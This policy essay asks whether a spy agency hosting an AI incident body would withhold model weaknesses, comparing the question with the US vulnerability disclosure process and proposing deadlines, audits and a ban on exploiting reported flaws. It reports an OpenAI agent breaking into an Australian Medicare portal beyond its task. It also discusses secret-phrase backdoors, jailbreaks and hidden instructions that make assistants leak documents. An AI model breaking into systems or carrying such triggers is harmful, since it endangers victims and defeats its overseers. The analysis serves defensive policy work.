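A planted behaviour triggered by a secret phrase is the nearest AI equivalent of Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number method that only someone with a secret number could break. An agency that found the phrase in a rival's model could use it for years. If the rival had planted it in an American model, the agency might keep quiet to see who used it. Counterintelligence officers have good reasons to watch before they act, but everyone who relies on the model is at risk while they wait, because the rival already knows the phrase.

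A security agency that learned of a dangerous AI capability through the incident body would have a head start in using it. Ben Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that a state with a model like Claude Mythos would probably want to use it for quiet intelligence work. The state would be finding flaws that nobody else knew about and would not want to draw attention to them. This secrecy would harm the owners of vulnerable systems, who could otherwise have started patching.

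The head start might be short. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the leading ones. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) saw no reason to think Mythos was unique, and noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Aisle's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because reproducing a published example may be much easier than finding the flaw in the first place.

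A report of a real incident can describe an ordinary software flaw. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's report described how the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password. If foreign ministries had been running the same software, a spy agency that received the report would have gained a zero-day without having to find or buy one. The victim needs such a report most and may have no other way to learn of the break-in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

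The table compares these kinds of knowledge with the software flaws that the VEP handles. Most of the entries are judgements, because measurements support only the software row.

| What the host knows | What it gains by silence | Who is harmed | Who could fix it | How soon others would find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Access to targets that run the product | Everyone else who runs it | The maker, then each user who installs the patch | Estimates run from 5.7% to 20% a year |
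| A way past a model's safeguards | Access to foreign systems built on the model | Users whose assistants leak, and victims of misuse | The developer, often only in part | Probably soon, if the trick is simple |
| Hidden or planted behaviour | A secret means of control, or a chance to watch whoever planted it | Everyone who relies on the model | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing it | Perhaps never |
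| A dangerous capability | A head start on rivals and defenders | Owners of the systems it can attack | The developer can limit access; software makers can patch | Perhaps within a year |
| A real incident | The technique, and any software flaw behind it | The victim, and others with the same weakness | The victim and the developer | Perhaps never, if the developer keeps quiet |

### Where the comparison with software fails

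A programmer can repair the missing length check in the file-sharing program with a few lines of code. A model's weakness usually comes from how its training data and training method interact, so there may be no single mistake to correct. Musser and colleagues, reporting on a 2022 workshop of security and AI specialists, warned that a fix might require expensive retraining, make the model worse at ordinary tasks, or be impossible. They expected developers to leave systems with known weaknesses online and reduce the danger in other ways. Developers now use filters to screen conversations, for example.

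An imperfect fix somewhat weakens the case for disclosure, because the retention formula includes only the harm a patch would have prevented. If a filter would stop 60% of attacks, telling the developer prevents at most 60% of the damage.

But a developer can deliver a fix to a model it hosts on its own computers far faster than Microsoft can deliver one to Windows. A new filter protects every user within minutes, and nobody has to install a patch, which many British hospitals failed to do before WannaCry.

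Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that make up the model, anyone can copy them and run the model privately. The developer can issue a safer version but cannot recall the old one, so every user is in roughly the same position as a hospital running Windows XP. Telling the developer about a flaw therefore achieves little. The host agency would do more good by warning the companies that run the model, which could add their own filters or stop using it. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the White House told developers in August that its testing programme would not include open-weight models, so the programme will produce no warnings about them.

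Stockpiled model weaknesses would probably also lose their usefulness faster than stockpiled exploits. Developers update some models often, and companies adapt others to their own needs. Musser and colleagues note that an attack that works on one version may fail on the next. That makes keeping a weakness secret less valuable, though an agency could keep using it against a ministry that never updates its copy of the model.

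People also disagree about what counts as a weakness. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone whose sunglasses confuse a facial recognition system. That person could be attacking the system or just wearing sunglasses because it is sunny. The VEP charter excludes ordinary features that an intruder misuses. If a model writes exploits on request, that is an ordinary feature of the model, so officials who applied the charter to AI without changing it could leave out dangerous capabilities.

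The VEP mainly decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw, but an AI developer often already knows about its model's dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2026), for example, set up Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, because of hacking abilities it had observed in its own model. A software flaw no longer goes through the VEP once its maker knows about it, but when a developer knows about a dangerous capability, the agency hosting an incident body still faces hard choices about whether to tell other developers, the makers of vulnerable software, allied governments or the public.

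Telling a developer may not lead to a fix either. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle vulnerability reports and found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies covered particular problems, prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time and jailbreaking only 27%. These figures probably overstate the neglect, because a company that excludes jailbreaks from its security programme may still send them to another team. But they do suggest that a host could pass on everything it knew and many weaknesses would still remain.

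### A weakness in two countries' models

Suppose testers at an incident body run by a spy agency discover a hidden instruction that makes an AI assistant hand over every document it has read. The instruction works on a hosted American model that thousands of companies use, and also on a rival state's model, which that state's ministries run on their own computers.

The agency thinks the ministries' documents are worth $30 million a year. Each year, there is a 40% chance that criminals find the trick. If they did, they could do $350 million of damage to users of the American model and $50 million to companies in Brazil that use the rival's model.

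If this were a flaw in Windows, one patch would protect the American companies and also lock the agency out of the ministries. Here there are two separate models, so the American developer can fix its own without changing the rival's. The agency could therefore tell the developer in private and go on reading the ministries' documents. Telling the developer would prevent $140 million of expected damage a year (40% of $350 million). The rival might notice that the American model had changed and work out why. If there is a 50% chance of that, the agency's expected loss is $15 million a year in intelligence, much less than the damage prevented.

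As with software, an agency that counted only a tenth of the damage would calculate a benefit of $14 million and keep quiet instead of disclosing.

The Brazilian companies do badly whatever the agency tells the American developer. Warning them would prevent $20 million of expected damage but would probably alert the rival, and the agency would then lose intelligence worth $30 million. With these numbers, even a host that counted everyone's losses equally would not warn them. A civilian host, with no intelligence to lose, would have no reason to withhold the warning.

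The two models might not share the weakness, because their developers train them on different data. The agency would then lose nothing by telling the American developer about the problem in its model, and this particular conflict would disappear.

### A hacking ability the host wants to use

In the second invented case, a developer submits a new model to the host on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 June. The host's testers use a method the developer never tried and find that the model can take over a popular make of office router. The agency would like to take over foreign targets' routers in the same way.

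The agency does better to tell the developer in confidence than to tell nobody. If it told nobody, the developer would release the model on schedule, and criminals would soon have the same ability. By telling the developer, the agency can ask it to block such requests from the public while leaving the agency's own use of the model alone. This gives the public some protection, but the agency doesn't tell the router's maker or the offices that use the router, because a patch would end its access to those routers.

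Suppose a freely available model will have the same ability by 1 January, and patching most of the routers takes six months. Their maker then has to hear about the problem by the previous 1 July. The agency could use the ability until then at fairly low risk, provided nobody else gains it first. If it waits until it sees criminals attacking routers, most offices will have no protection for months.

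The VEP would cover the router flaws that the model found, with the usual exceptions, but its charter doesn't require the agency to submit the testers' method, which might reveal another fifty flaws.

Press accounts differ somewhat on how the NSA uses Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* attributes the claim that the agency uses it in attacks to the Financial Times. The milder New York Times account in Defense One describes experimental use, in which the agency tests the defences of American military networks and evaluates how well Mythos finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

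Neither account shows that the NSA withheld anything, since Anthropic already knew what Mythos could do and had offered it to defenders. ChinaTalk describes Glasswing as an attempt to build a private-sector vulnerabilities equities process. Both accounts make it plausible, though, that an agency would want to use the abilities it assesses. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models", but he did not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model.

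### Why a host might keep quiet

A security agency might withhold a weakness because it wants to exploit it or because it fears the consequences of publishing it. Both look the same to outsiders, but one way to tell them apart is to check whether the agency has told the developer. An agency that wants to exploit the weakness has to hide it from the developer, who might fix it, while one that fears publication has good reason to tell the developer and keep the details from everyone else.

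Some details are too dangerous to publish. If a model gives someone useful instructions for making a virus more contagious, a report that printed the prompt and the answer would give those instructions to every reader. Developers can block the prompt in a hosted model, but nobody can quickly protect people against a new virus. The host agency could still publish that the model gave dangerous help, when the developer learned of it, and whether a fix is in place. The danger therefore justifies removing a few pages from a report, but seldom justifies withholding the whole report.

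Classification can keep a finding from outsiders even when nobody has decided that it is dangerous. Staff who work on classified networks write classified reports, and someone then has to find time to prepare a version for people without clearances. Developers may never learn the results of the classified tests under the June order, for example. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes an objection from Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A developer that doesn't know why its model crossed the threshold can't dispute the result or reduce the risk.

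Secrecy may have spread to civilian testers. In *CAISI Letter*, sent to two White House officials on 26 June, US senator Budd (2026) raised a Wall Street Journal report that the government had told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing its findings. Budd asked the officials to let the centre publish as much as possible. A month earlier, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) had relayed a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test models. If both newspapers are right, the centre stopped publishing just as the security agencies gained influence over testing. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show who gave the instruction, and the centre may still share all its findings with developers.

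Governments may also withhold flaws to protect their own companies. Budd praised the centre for publishing security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, so that American businesses could avoid them. Reports of flaws in American models would help those businesses just as much, but could cost American developers sales. Trump rejected an earlier draft of the June order that would have given the government 90 days with each model, because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

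This motive has little to do with spying. A commerce ministry would probably feel it more strongly than an intelligence agency, so moving an incident body to a civilian department might replace one reason for silence with another. The motive doesn't always lead to silence, as the joint American and British report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

### How nuclear secrets reached a developer

A security agency can sometimes turn secret knowledge into something a company can use. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains nuclear weapons and tries to stop their spread. The company wanted to know whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its staff could not judge this well because much of what makes an answer dangerous is classified.

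NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

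Testing the classifier was also difficult because the NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, Anthropic wrote more than 300 test prompts and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the right labels, and Anthropic made changes and tested it again.

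The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the prompts must have been harmful, since the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed made up 3.8% of the whole test. Only about 80 of the 300 prompts were therefore harmless. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could classify 80 harmless prompts without a mistake, so the test is fairly weak evidence of how often it would flag innocent people.

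The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on real conversations. During a period of news from the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reported these results itself while promoting the partnership as a model for others, and it offered to share the approach with the rest of the industry.

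The case shows that officials can warn a developer despite classification if they are willing to write a version they can share. The choice was easy for the NNSA, because its job is to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and it had nothing to gain from a chatbot that helped people build them. It also had its own reasons to make Claude safer, since Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners were looking for ways to use Claude in top-secret settings. An agency that breaks into foreign networks would face a harder choice over a model's hacking ability, because a warning could lead the developer to restrict an ability the agency wants to use.

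### What a security host does well

The nuclear work required people with clearances. Testing for some biological risks probably does too, because the tester has to know which details matter. A security agency may also recognise an attack that a company cannot. If a developer reports a strange jailbreak, an agency that watches foreign hackers might know that one group has been using it for months, and could say which industries the group is likely to attack next.

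A collection of unfixed weaknesses also needs protection from theft. Classified networks should be harder to break into than those of a small civilian office, although both the NSA and the CIA have lost hacking tools. Ian Levy's argument for keeping Britain's cyber defenders inside GCHQ also applies here. If the incident body were outside the security agency, the agency would still find model weaknesses and might not report them to it.

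Civilian testers can do much of this without a spy agency in charge. Anthropic describes working with the American and British testing institutes on weaknesses in its safeguards. It gave their testers direct access to its filters' scores, which helped them refine their attacks, and the two sides spoke daily at critical moments. These government testers evidently told Anthropic what they found. Security clearances matter much more for nuclear and biological dangers than for the average jailbreak.

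### OpenAI's 84 days

A host can share only what it knows, and developers also withhold information. The Medicare breach is the best-documented example. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

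Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. They emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI had therefore known about the breach for at least 29 days before the email.

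The email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They found the message about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. Until then, anyone else who discovered the weakness could have used it.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone. That is a common and understandable reason for delay, since an early report may be wrong. But the victim needed only a few facts to shut down the portal. Kwon accepted this and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

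SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, citing the New York Times, reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum more than a year earlier. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because the forum held no customer data.

The Australian government was not especially open either. On 18 September the head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Services Australia is not a spy agency, so he presumably wanted to finish the investigation and manage the news. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email.

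The order in which officials heard about the breach also matters for the choice of host. The Australian Signals Directorate, which like the NSA both spies and defends, learned of it on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute, the civilian body that studies such failures, heard only four days later, when someone in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told it. Nothing in the messages suggests that the directorate was hiding anything, and it helped Services Australia and arranged a call with OpenAI's engineers. Officials treated the breach as a computer security problem and didn't think of the AI specialists. An incident body inside a security agency could easily make the same mistake.

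### Would companies stop reporting?

Companies have reasons to stay silent whoever hosts the incident body. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Australia's inquiry is considering whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The email that revealed the breach also started the investigation, and a company that discovers a similar breach will remember that.

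Developers have more reason to worry about reporting incidents if a security agency runs the incident body. A developer that reports an unfixed weakness to a spy agency can't be sure the agency won't exploit it, and customers abroad may suspect that it will. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out about an incident it hasn't reported, and that discovery would cost it $50 million. The expected cost of staying silent is then $10 million. If reporting would cost $6 million in legal fees and bad publicity, the company reports. If foreign customers would also cancel $5 million of contracts because the report went to a spy agency, reporting would cost $11 million and the company stays silent.

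With a 5% chance of discovery, silence would cost only $2.5 million, and the company would not volunteer a report to either kind of host. The choice of host therefore matters most for incidents that have a fair chance of being discovered anyway. For something like the Medicare breach, which might never have been discovered, a friendlier host would probably not have been enough to prompt a report.

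Anthropic's experience shows why a company might distrust an incident body run by a security agency, and why it might cooperate anyway. The Department of Defense called the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to relax limits on military uses of its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos anyway. Anthropic was fighting the department in court while supplying one of its agencies. A company in that position might well worry that if it reported a failure honestly, the government would cite the report in court.

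But it kept working with the NSA, and other large developers have shown little reluctance to deal with the government. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the Commerce Department's centre early access to their models, and the centre said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Around the same time, seven AI companies agreed to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks. These companies want government contracts, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with a security agency that hosts the incident body. But handing over a model they are proud of is easier than describing a failure, so their willingness to share models is only modest evidence that they would report failures.

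Independent researchers, foreign developers and victims abroad have less to gain from working with a security agency and would probably be the first to stop reporting. A researcher in Berlin who finds a jailbreak can publish it or go straight to the developer. A hospital in Brazil that is attacked by an American company's agent may not want the NSA to know how the agent got in. China requires software makers to report flaws, but a government can't compel people outside its borders. A host that depended on voluntary reports would also find it hard to notice the loss, because reports would also fall if there were fewer incidents.

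## What rules could limit withholding?

Reformers have been proposing rules against needless secrecy since 2013. The US government has accepted several proposals for explaining how it makes decisions, such as publishing its criteria, but has mostly rejected those that would take control from the intelligence agencies. An AI incident body run by a security agency would need some of the rejected rules. The most useful would probably be a legal ban on using reported weaknesses for attack, because it would remove the agency's main reason to withhold them.

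### What became of the early advice

The President's Review Group wanted the government to use zero-days rarely and only for short periods. In January 2014, a month after the panel reported, President Obama made disclosure the default, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. This partly met the goal of rare use, but the government never adopted the limit to short periods, and the charter still allows any number of yearly renewals of a decision to withhold.

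In their 2016 paper, Schwartz and Knake also accepted some secrecy. They thought police might be justified in keeping a flaw secret until an investigation ends if it is the only way to follow a suspect. But Schwartz and Knake wanted agencies to disclose each flaw once it had served its purpose, or sooner if the risks came to outweigh the benefits. The table compares their main proposals with the rules in 2026.

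| Proposal in 2016 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An executive order that binds every agency | A charter instead |
| Public criteria for decisions | Published in 2017 |
| Disclosure once a flaw has served its purpose | Yearly review, with unlimited renewals |
| No non-disclosure agreements with sellers | Agencies can still sign them |
| Homeland Security as secretariat | Still the NSA |
| Yearly public counts of flaws found, disclosed and retained, with the average time held | The law requires public counts only of flaws disclosed and patched |
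| Audits ordered by Congress | Inspectors general can audit, but don't have to |

CyberScoop reported that several security experts harshly criticized the paper, while Hennessey (2016), in *Vulnerabilities Equities Reform That Makes Everyone (And No One) Happy*, called some of its steps useful and others counterproductive.

Schwartz and Knake also proposed spending more on finding flaws, an idea that drew less notice. They argued that an agency often keeps a flaw because it has no replacement. They wanted agencies to start looking for a substitute as soon as the board votes to retain a flaw, so that they could disclose the old one quickly. An agency that needs ten working exploits must find about 1.4 flaws a year if each lasts 6.9 years, as in the RAND study, but 20 a year if it replaces each one after six months. AI may make such a search affordable, but the agency would still have to guard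 a steady supply of new exploits, and each patch could help targets discover past operations.

### What the PATCH Act would have changed

U.S. Congress' *Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act of 2017* (2017), or PATCH Act, would have written the process into law. The bill was in some ways stricter than the charter the White House published six months later. It had no exception for non-disclosure agreements or sensitive operations. Flaws the maker already knew about would still have gone to the board unless someone had publicly explained how to exploit them. The board would have had to consider the risks to people in foreign countries and publish the number of flaws it withheld.

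The bill was weaker in other respects. It set no deadline for telling a maker about a particular flaw, and it required "periodic" reviews without saying how often. It also lacked a default in favour of disclosure. Nothing in its text guaranteed that the government would disclose most of the flaws it knew about, although *OTI Applauds Introduction of the PATCH Act* (2017), from the advocacy group New America's Open Technology Institute, described the bill as ensuring this.

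The board's membership might even have favoured secrecy. Homeland Security would have chaired it and Commerce would have had a seat, but the other four of the six permanent seats would have gone to the FBI, the CIA, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. State, Treasury and Energy, which have permanent seats under the charter, would have joined only for matters in their own areas.

Two former officials discussed the bill in FCW's *What the PATCH Act doesn't do* (2017). Schwartz liked the oversight provisions and the choice of Homeland Security, but preferred an executive order because each president could adapt it. Michael Daniel warned that the bill gave the board no staff and no clear way to settle disputes. He also thought the agency that found a flaw should sometimes tell the maker itself, whereas the bill sent every disclosure through Homeland Security.

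FCW added that the bill would not have prevented WannaCry, since Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier. That is true of a law passed in 2017, but if a similar law had been in force when the NSA found the EternalBlue flaw, other departments could at least have argued for disclosure years before the attack.

Congress took no major action on either version after its introduction on 17 May 2017, according to LegiScan's *US HB2481* (2017) and ProPublica's *S.1157* (2017). The charter probably reduced pressure for a law, because it gave critics some of what they wanted without a vote in Congress.

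### Could rival states compare their secrets?

These reforms concern one government, which may fear that disclosure would only help a rival that keeps secret the flaws it has found. But if both governments hold the same flaw, each could gain from a patch. It is hard for them to discover shared flaws without revealing what each holds. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system designed to find these overlaps while keeping the flaws secret.

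Suppose the United States and a rival both hold the file-sharing flaw. Each writes a standard description giving the type of mistake, the product and the name of the faulty function. Software converts the description into a hash, a fixed-length code that is practically impossible to reverse. Identical descriptions produce identical hashes.

The simplest design would put all the hashes in a shared record and look for duplicates. Reinhold and colleagues built a prototype like this and found a serious weakness. A state could generate huge numbers of plausible descriptions, hash them and compare the hashes with its own copy of the record. Any match would reveal a flaw that a rival knew about, without the rival ever finding out.

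Their main design uses secure multi-party computation, a method that lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing one another's data. It works as follows:

- Each state enters the hashes of its flaws and adds random dummy entries, which hide the size of its stockpile.
- For every flaw, it also supplies two secret codes, one meaning "only you have this" and the other "someone else has it too".
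- The states' computers jointly compare the hashes and release the appropriate code for each flaw.

Everyone can see the released codes, but only the state that supplied a code knows what it means. The United States would learn that at least one other participant had the file-sharing flaw, but not which participant. It could then decide whether to tell the maker.

Computing power is not the main obstacle. Reinhold and colleagues estimated that five states with up to 500 flaws each could compare them in 31 minutes, and that fifteen states with 1,000 flaws each would need about eight hours.

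Making the descriptions match is harder, because the system will miss an overlap if one state calls the mistake a missing length check and another calls it a memory error. Vaguer descriptions would produce more matches, but some would be false, and a state might give up a valuable flaw that nobody else had. The designers therefore prefer to miss some real matches. They also acknowledge that several states could collude to manipulate the results.

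The political problems seem worse. Rivals would have to cooperate on every comparison, and they could leave out their most valuable flaws. A state could also enter a guess to find out whether anyone else held a particular flaw. A match does not oblige anyone to disclose the flaw, so a state might quietly protect its own military computers and keep using the flaw against others. The proposal called for a trial between states as future work.

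In the stockpiling game described earlier, disclosure became the better choice once it would remove more than 60% of a rival's flaws. Even an imperfect system could give two governments a rough idea of their overlap, which they now lack, if both entered their flaws honestly. The method would be harder to use for AI models, because two states could exploit the same weakness with completely different prompts, and a model has no named function that both would enter.

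### New proposals, and a company that chooses first

In September 2026 Daniel called for changes to the process he had once revived, because he and Jason Healey expect AI to find a very large number of flaws. In July, Healey (2026) had argued in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that widespread flaws could again become the main cause of security incidents. He recalled that in 2003 his investment bank cut off its internet access for a week while it patched the flaw exploited by a worm called SQL Slammer.

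Arithmetic supports the concern about volume. If agencies submitted 1,000 flaws a year, the Equities Review Board would have about 83 to consider at each monthly meeting, which would take about seven hours at five minutes each. The board could approve most recommendations in batches, but it would then rely on the agencies that wrote them.

Others want broader changes. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says governments should consider "how and when (not whether)" to tell a software maker about a flaw. Under that rule, they could delay disclosure but not withhold a flaw permanently. An article presented in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls for coordination among governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations. That could speed up repairs, but more people would know about each flaw before a patch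 existed.

Rapid7, a security company, comes closer to proposing an equities process for AI. It wants the government to update the VEP, and it wants AI developers to disclose their models' capabilities in a standard form. These disclosures would cover dangerous capabilities, which the VEP leaves out. But a developer can only report abilities it has noticed, and a standard form would not settle what a government should do with abilities its own testers discover.

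Anthropic has made some of these choices itself through Project Glasswing. According to *AI Vulnerability Discovery Arms Race*, a post on a personal website, the company committed $100 million in usage credits and gave access only to 12 launch partners, including itself. The others were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Other organisations could not use Glasswing to scan their own code.

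Starting with such firms makes defensive sense because Microsoft, for example, can patch a flaw in Windows without asking a government board, which benefits millions of users. But a small company that makes hospital software gets no such head start and has to wait for someone with access to examine its product and report what they find. Anthropic doesn't spy on foreign governments, but it does have commercial interests, and a company choosing who gets early access could favour its best customers.

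The partners also built up a large collection of flaws that they had not yet disclosed. They presumably wanted the flaws fixed, unlike an agency that keeps flaws for attack, but the collection would be just as useful to a thief.

In early May, the administration proposed mandatory vetting of new models before release, modelled on drug approval, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. The June order made the reviews voluntary instead. Mandatory vetting would have reduced a company's power to choose who learns first, but it could also have given security agencies more to withhold.

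### Deadlines for telling the developer

A rule could require an incident body to tell the affected developer about a weakness within seven days of receiving a report. This would address the open-ended delay that the VEP permits while agencies argue. The seven days should start when the report arrives, because an agency that had to act only after "confirming" a weakness could study it for months.

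Under a fixed deadline, some early reports will be wrong, and the developer's engineers will waste time on them. The rule can also force disclosure when withholding would do less harm. In the earlier example of a weakness in two countries' models, telling the American developer was clearly worthwhile, but warning the companies in Brazil sacrificed intelligence worth more than the damage it prevented. Legislators might therefore apply the deadline only to domestic developers, but the Brazilian companies would then remain exposed.

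The host could meet the deadline with a useless message. It might write on the sixth day that an assistant "may be vulnerable to hidden instructions", which its developer surely knows. Or it might email an address that nobody reads, much as OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare breach to an inbox for public tips. The rule should require the host to send the model version and the exact input that triggers the weakness, and to get an acknowledgement from a named person at the company.

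The host may sometimes need longer to notify a company. If an employee planted a hidden behaviour in a model, for example, an ordinary notice could alert the culprit. A judge could allow a 30-day delay to give investigators time to find a safe contact at the company, without giving the agency an indefinite exception.

A second time limit could end an agency's permission to withhold a flaw after 90 days unless the board renewed it. The charter already requires yearly reviews, but missing one doesn't require the agency to tell the developer or the public about the flaw. With automatic expiry, the developer would get the details if the board took no action.

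If the body were holding back 200 findings, the board would face about 800 renewals a year, or 67 at each monthly meeting. A busy board might approve the whole list in one vote and still comply with the rule. The law could make this harder by requiring a separate reason for each finding and approval from a more senior official at each renewal. For example, the chair could approve the first renewal and a cabinet secretary the second.

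### Who sees the reports, and who decides?

A chair from outside the intelligence agencies would stop the host agency from being the sole judge of its own interests. Britain has a similar arrangement, in which its cyber defenders chair the senior levels of the process, although they belong to GCHQ. A civilian chair might take months to get a security clearance and understand less about how attackers would use a weakness. The intelligence agencies might also show an outsider fewer of their discoveries, which was Ian Levy's worry about separating the defenders from GCHQ.

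The host could easily make the chair powerless by choosing a recently retired intelligence officer, preparing the agenda itself and letting the other members outvote the chair. The PATCH Act had some of these weaknesses because it gave intelligence and law enforcement members a majority and provided no separate staff. A useful chair would need a few technical staff, the power to order disclosure and direct access to the log of incoming reports to know which cases were missing.

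Separating the people who receive reports from those who run offensive operations guards against a different danger, that of a warning meant for defenders being used for attack. Government bodies already keep some of this work apart, and Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* notes that their coordinated disclosure policies are separate from the VEP. An incident body could store its reports on a network that offensive staff cannot enter, record every search, and bar its employees from moving to an offensive unit for two years.

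The wall would also reassure companies. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the questions for firms considering Gold Eagle and similar programmes. A company is more likely to describe a failure honestly if it knows who can read the description.

But the offensive side may recognise an attack that puzzles the receivers, and asking about it would reveal part of the report. An agency could also separate the two sides formally but put one director in charge of both, who could then pass on a "summary for awareness" containing everything an operator needed. China's example shows that even separate organisations offer little protection if one can forward reports to the other.

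### A ban on attacking with reported weaknesses

A legal ban on using reported flaws would go further than a wall. In the earlier retention rule, V is the yearly value of using a flaw. If the agency may not use the flaws people report, V is zero for those flaws and the rule always favours disclosure. Security experts asked the EU to adopt this ban in 2023, but lawmakers left it out.

A ban on exploiting flaws that outsiders report could deprive the agency of intelligence, since a reported flaw might give access to a hostile government's computers. The ban could also shut down existing operations. If it covered flaws that the agency had already found itself, any outsider who reported one would end the agency's use of it, and a foreign intelligence service could report flaws for that purpose.

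The ban could instead cover only what the agency learns from reports. But then an official could read a report, ask an offensive team to examine the same part of the software, and call the result an independent discovery. Outsiders would find that claim hard to disprove.

The agency could file a dated, sealed description of every weakness it already holds with an outside inspector. If a report later describes the same weakness, the inspector can check whether the agency's record is older. The agency could keep using weaknesses it had recorded before the report, subject to the usual review, but not ones it recorded afterward. Storing the descriptions as hashes could keep them from becoming another collection worth stealing, though hashes would have the same trouble with inconsistent descriptions as ExTRUST.

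This would not cover every case. A report about one jailbreak might teach an agency how to find ten more, and it is hard to say which of those the agency learned from the report. The law would also have to apply to allies and contractors, or the agency could pass the method to them. And a ban on attack removes only one motive for withholding. Officials could still hide a weakness to protect a domestic company or avoid embarrassment, so the deadline would still be necessary.

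### Counts and audits

Published figures would make it harder to hide a growing stockpile behind a high disclosure rate. Schwartz and Knake noted that GCHQ had announced 20 disclosures for the first quarter of 2016. Totals could reveal somewhat more about AI than about other software, because AI has only a few leading developers. If the host reported withholding one weakness in a particular country's models, a developer there might guess that it was the target. Reporting in broad categories after a year's delay would help, as it would for other software.

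An average time to disclosure can obscure long delays. Suppose the body receives 100 findings, tells developers about 95 of them after two days and has kept the other five secret for three years. The average time before disclosure is two days, because it leaves out everything still secret. Including all 100 findings raises the average to about 57 days, which still obscures the five old cases. A better report would give the number of findings the body has withheld for more than 90 days and the age of the oldest. It should also group findings by underlying weakness. Otherwise, the host could disclose 40 versions of one jailbreak and count them as 40 disclosures.

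Someone outside the agency has to read the files to judge whether the decisions were reasonable, because no one can tell that from numbers. Schwartz and Knake wanted Congress to order audits by inspectors general and by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. Under the U.S. Congress bill, the board would only review the annual reports, which is much less useful if an agency has left something out of them.

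Auditors who understand AI and hold security clearances are scarce and expensive, and each one is another person who might leak secrets. The agency could also satisfy them with tidy paperwork, or let them inspect only cases that reflect well on it. The auditors should therefore choose their own sample from the complete log of reports.

The auditors could also send in test reports. A developer could leave a harmless weakness in a test model, and the auditors could report it through the normal channel to see whether the developer hears about it. If the host withheld a fifth of such reports at random, 20 tests would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one withheld report. If it withheld one in twenty, the chance would be 64%. The weaknesses would have to look valuable to a spy, since an agency that withholds only its best finds would pass on all the others.

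### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some findings, such as a prompt that produces instructions for a more contagious virus, need a separate disclosure procedure. Without one, a host may tell nobody out of caution or carelessly tell everyone.

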